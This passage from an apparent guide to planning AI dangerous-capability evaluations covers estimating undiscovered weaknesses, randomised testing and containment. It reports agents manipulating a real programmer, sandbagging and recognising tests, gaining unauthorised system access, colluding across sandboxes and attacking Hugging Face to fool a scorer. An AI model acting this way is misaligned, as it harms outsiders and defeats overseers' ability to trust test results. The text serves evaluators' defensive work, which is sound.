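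Suppose testers record 80 findings of 25 kinds. Twelve kinds appear once, five appear twice, and the other eight account for the remaining 58 findings. The estimated chance that the next finding will be of a new kind is 12/80, or 15%. If we remove one of the 80 findings at random, there is a 15% chance that it was the only one of its kind, and so would be new to the other 79. The chance that the next finding will be new to all 80 is about the same.

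The usual approximation gives a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the true chance that the next finding is of a new kind could be anywhere from about 4% to 26%. Even so, the next 20 findings would probably include two or three new kinds, which is a good reason to keep exploring. If just one of the 80 findings had been of a kind seen only once, more exploration of the same sort would probably add little.

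The estimate is easy to distort. Merging four of the singles into kinds already seen would lower it to 10%, so the evaluator should decide beforehand how to sort weaknesses into kinds. A tester who finds a weakness and tries ten variations on it adds ten repeats, which makes the search look more complete than it is. Counting each kind once per session mostly avoids this.

Good–Turing estimation also measures how common the undiscovered kinds are, not how dangerous they are. A kind that makes up 1% of findings has about a 45% chance of being absent from a set of 80, and it could be the most dangerous kind. The estimate also covers only what the search could reach. If every tester types English messages into a chat window, the estimate provides no information about what the model could do with a laboratory robot. Changing the testers, tools and languages is therefore more useful than adding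 hours to the same search.

An incident that fits none of the rows is a sign that the list is too short. In July 2026, an agent in one of AISI's cyber tests invented several people and used them to pressure a real programmer into accepting malicious code. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute had never seen an agent try to manipulate real people this way. An evaluator whose cyber category covered only technical attacks would have had no row for it.

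### Attackers who look for gaps

The allocation rule treats misuse as a matter of chance, but an attacker can choose where to attack. That is the reason to use the smallest-worst-case rule described earlier. Game theory also supports choosing some checks at random.

Suppose an evaluator has time to test only one of two categories, the model has crossed the threshold in both, and testing a category always leads to effective safeguards for it. Without safeguards, an attacker could cause a loss of 10 in the first category or 5 in the second. If the evaluator always tests the first, the attacker uses the second and causes a loss of 5. If the evaluator tests the first with probability two thirds and the second with probability one third, the attacker can expect to cause a loss of only about 3.3, whichever category they choose. Los Angeles airport began using this kind of reasoning in 2007 to randomise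 its road checkpoints and dog patrols.

The airport's attackers have to commit to a plan before they know where the patrols are, but people who misuse a released model can usually try it first and see which requests it refuses. In the example, they would always pick the untested category, and the expected loss would be 6.7, which is worse than if the evaluator had always tested the first category. Random checks are therefore more useful when somebody has to prepare in advance. For instance, a developer that knows which tasks an outside evaluator will run can tune its model or filters to them, and drawing the tasks at random from a private pool makes that harder.

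Attackers may not know where testing was thin, which is one objection to planning for the worst case. Most criminals don't read system cards, and a ransomware gang won't take up virology just because virology got only 20 hours of testing. The objection seems right for choices between distant categories, so minimizing expected loss is the better default there. It is less convincing within a category, where an attacker who wants to break into a hospital can easily switch methods, or for a state that has the resources to probe everything. In those cases, the evaluator should make sure that no route goes almost untested.

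After release, the developer can check whether misuse reports cluster in the categories that got the fewest hours. If they do, attackers may be finding the gaps, or the priors may have been too low. Either way, those categories need more hours or immediate safeguards.

### Models that recognise a test

Recent models often suspect that they are in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes pre-release tests of several new models. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, in 96% of runs Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

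A model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave as it would have anyway, so the 96% figure doesn't show that the results were wrong. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's finding that test awareness appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about whether this made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

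The effect can go in either direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved the results a lot if the stated purpose was correct and worsened them a lot if it was not.

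peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that a general hint was enough for one new model. In a task that invited cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. For Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative.

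These studies measured how models behave, not whether they hide dangerous knowledge. In an older example closer to that problem, Claude 3.7 was told that a high biology score would prevent its release. The model planned to give some wrong answers, then guessed that this was a test of its ethics and answered correctly. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues use this example in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) to argue that evaluators should plan for models that reason about the test itself.

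They also show that a clean result is much weaker evidence if the model might behave differently in tests and in use. In their example, a coding assistant has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned one would produce insecure code 1% of the time. After 1,000 clean tests, the probability that it is misaligned falls below 1 in 20,000. But if there is a 10% chance that a misaligned assistant can recognise every test and behave well in all of them, the probability after the same 1,000 tests is still about 9%.

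| Clean tests | Chance of misalignment if the assistant can't recognise tests | Chance if a misaligned assistant might recognise them all |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27% | 30% |
| 300 | 4.7% | 12.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | Almost zero | 9.1% |

After the first few hundred tests, almost all of the remaining risk comes from a bias that every test shares. Another 9,000 tests would cost nine times as much as the first 1,000 and barely reduce that risk.

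Some of that money would be much better spent on finding out whether the bias exists. The evaluator can run the same task with and without a hint that it is a test. By the sample-size formula used earlier, about 25 runs of each kind would detect a change as large as the one in Fable 5.2 with 80% power. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with real use is a stricter check, but it requires the developer's help, and real users rarely ask for weapons.

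If the hint changes the score, the evaluator should make the tests more realistic or train the model directly on the task. Barnett and Thiergart think such training might overcome deliberate underperformance where people can supply examples, such as known software flaws. It can't do so for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of yet.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they recreated AISI's July test and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The case is simpler for capabilities, because a working attack demonstrates the capability whatever the model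 believed about its target.

### One set-up behind many clean results

Bias can also come from the evaluator's tools. In Barnett and Thiergart's example, better software greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's score without any change to the model. An evaluator who had used the weaker software in 30 categories could have wrongly cleared the model in many of them at once.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fault that spread in this way. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems in four incidents, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access.

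Anthropic first used an AI agent to scan about 141,000 transcripts for these incidents and found three. That scan missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and staff discovered the fourth incident only after they began assembling files for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

An evaluator can often notice a shared fault by comparing scores with forecasts across categories. In the earlier example, forecasts had a standard deviation of 8 points, and half the variance was common to all categories. By chance alone, a new model would average 10 or more points below forecast across ten categories only about 5% of the time. Such a shortfall may mean that the model is weaker all round than the trend predicted, or that the set-up is at fault.

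Rerunning the previous model in the new set-up on a few tasks from each category helps distinguish these explanations. If its scores also fall by 10 points, the set-up is almost certainly the cause. If they don't, the new model may really be weaker, but it may also be underperforming on purpose or need different tools. Positive controls can detect the same faults, but this check needs only a few new runs because the old model's original scores already exist.

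A second set-up gives further protection. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a set-up hides every dangerous capability. If another team builds its own and the two fail independently, the chance that both hide everything is 1%. If both teams hire the same contractor, that chance could still be close to 10%. The second team doesn't have to repeat all 30 categories, because a few from different fields would probably reveal a fault this broad.

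### Easy scores, old tests and late cuts

CSIS observes that AI development rewards skills that are easy to validate, such as coding. Evaluation budgets also shift toward capabilities that are easy to measure. A program can score a thousand hacking attempts overnight, while a biology planning exercise takes weeks and produces a few ratings that people argue about. A manager who needs results soon will find it easier to approve the hacking attempts.

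The evaluator can detect the drift by comparing planned hours with hours spent. If biology was supposed to get 265 hours and got 120, someone should explain why before the release decision. Paying the biologists from a separate budget also helps, because a busy cyber team then can't use up the biologists' time.

Saturated tests keep running for a similar reason. They already work, earlier scores make the charts look complete, and no one gets credit for deleting them. Suppose a question set has a threshold of 80% and the last three models scored 97%, 98% and 98%. The next model will almost certainly pass, so running the full set wastes money. But a small sample of the questions is worth keeping, because a sudden drop to 60% would suggest a broken tool or deliberate underperformance.

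Before each run, the team can write down the result it predicts and the result that would change its decision. If the predictions keep coming true and are never close to the result that would change the decision, the team can retire the test and spend the money on a harder one.

Judgements can also go out of date. AISI had long let agents use the open internet during some cyber tests, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. If each judgement expired at a set point, such as the release of the next top model, someone would have to review it.

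Deadlines do the most damage to studies that take a long time to start. In the six-category example, suppose the release date is moved earlier and the team loses 265 of its 600 expert hours. The quickest response is to drop category B, whose planned work takes exactly that many hours and has produced nothing yet. The plan then averts a loss of 6.84. Reallocating the remaining 335 hours by the allocation rule would give B about 124 hours and avert 7.95.

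A team can do this only if B's test still works at less than half its planned length. If it doesn't, the team should start B's test first, so that a late cut falls on work it can shorten. It also helps to agree in advance what to cut if time runs short, preferably with someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the release date.

### When the test itself does harm

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests how well they can exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through a shared system for installing software packages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

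Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, so they looked for ways to fool the scoring program. They appear to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Similarly, in some runs from AISI's own incident that month, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going outside the test. Checking that every task has a solution therefore makes a test safer as well as more accurate.

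Investigating the attack was expensive. OpenAI planned for outside researchers to spend two days at its offices, but they needed six. METR estimates that they used about $400,000 in model access, which would pay for more than 100 full runs of AISI's 71-task cyber suite at the prices assumed earlier. METR's investigators largely did not examine the causes in training. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of an incident, including its causes, could take weeks or months.

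AISI lost time instead. Agents took harmful actions in only 10 of 122 runs, but the pause described earlier lasted about nine weeks, during which several AISI teams worked on security with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

Containment therefore belongs in the evaluation budget from the start. Suppose ten people run cyber tests, and poor containment creates a 5% chance of an incident that stops their work for nine weeks. The expected loss is 4.5 person-weeks, so containment work that prevents the incident saves time on average if it takes less than that. This estimate excludes harm to outsiders, which could easily be the larger loss.

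The cost is rising because ordinary isolation no longer works against the best models. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a security researcher who tested GPT 5.6-Cyber and concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) can't contain such an agent. Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, advises evaluators to limit an agent's permissions, give it passwords that expire quickly, practise shutting the test down, and work out beforehand how the agent could misuse its tools. It warns against relying only on instructions to the model. AISI (2026) agrees that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

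AISI now also monitors evaluations as they run. In July, its general security system issued an alert only on the third day after the behaviour began, when it detected traffic through Tor, a network that hides where data comes from.

Containment can make a test less realistic. A real attacker has the internet, so a model that fails in a closed network might succeed outside it. An evaluator can reduce the difference by copying the public tools the task requires into the closed network. With any clean result, the evaluator should also report what the model couldn't reach.

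Most of this spending goes to setup, which cyber and loss-of-control tests can often share by using one secure environment. If the evaluator can't afford a secure environment, it is safer to skip the test and treat the threshold as crossed.

### What to record

CSIS recommends that government agencies require audit logs, and that developers disclose enough for an audit without publishing instructions for misuse. An evaluator can do this by giving the auditor a full record and publishing a shorter one, which also avoids telling attackers where testing was thin. The auditor should receive the first three items below before testing starts, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

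1. Every category considered, including those left out, with the reason for each choice.
2. For each category, the harm, the people who might cause it, what they could already do without the model, and the barrier that the model might remove.
3. The prior, severity and cost estimates with their ranges, who supplied them, and which result would change which decision.
4. Planned and actual expert hours, compute and days, with the date and reason for every change.
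5. The number of independent trials, the limits on each attempt, the results of positive controls, and which categories shared the same tools, graders or contractor.
6. The findings from open-ended exploration, sorted into kinds, with the number seen only once.
7. Any sign that the model recognised the tests, and how its results changed with and without a hint.
8. The model's internet access, the safeguards switched off for testing, and every action outside the task.
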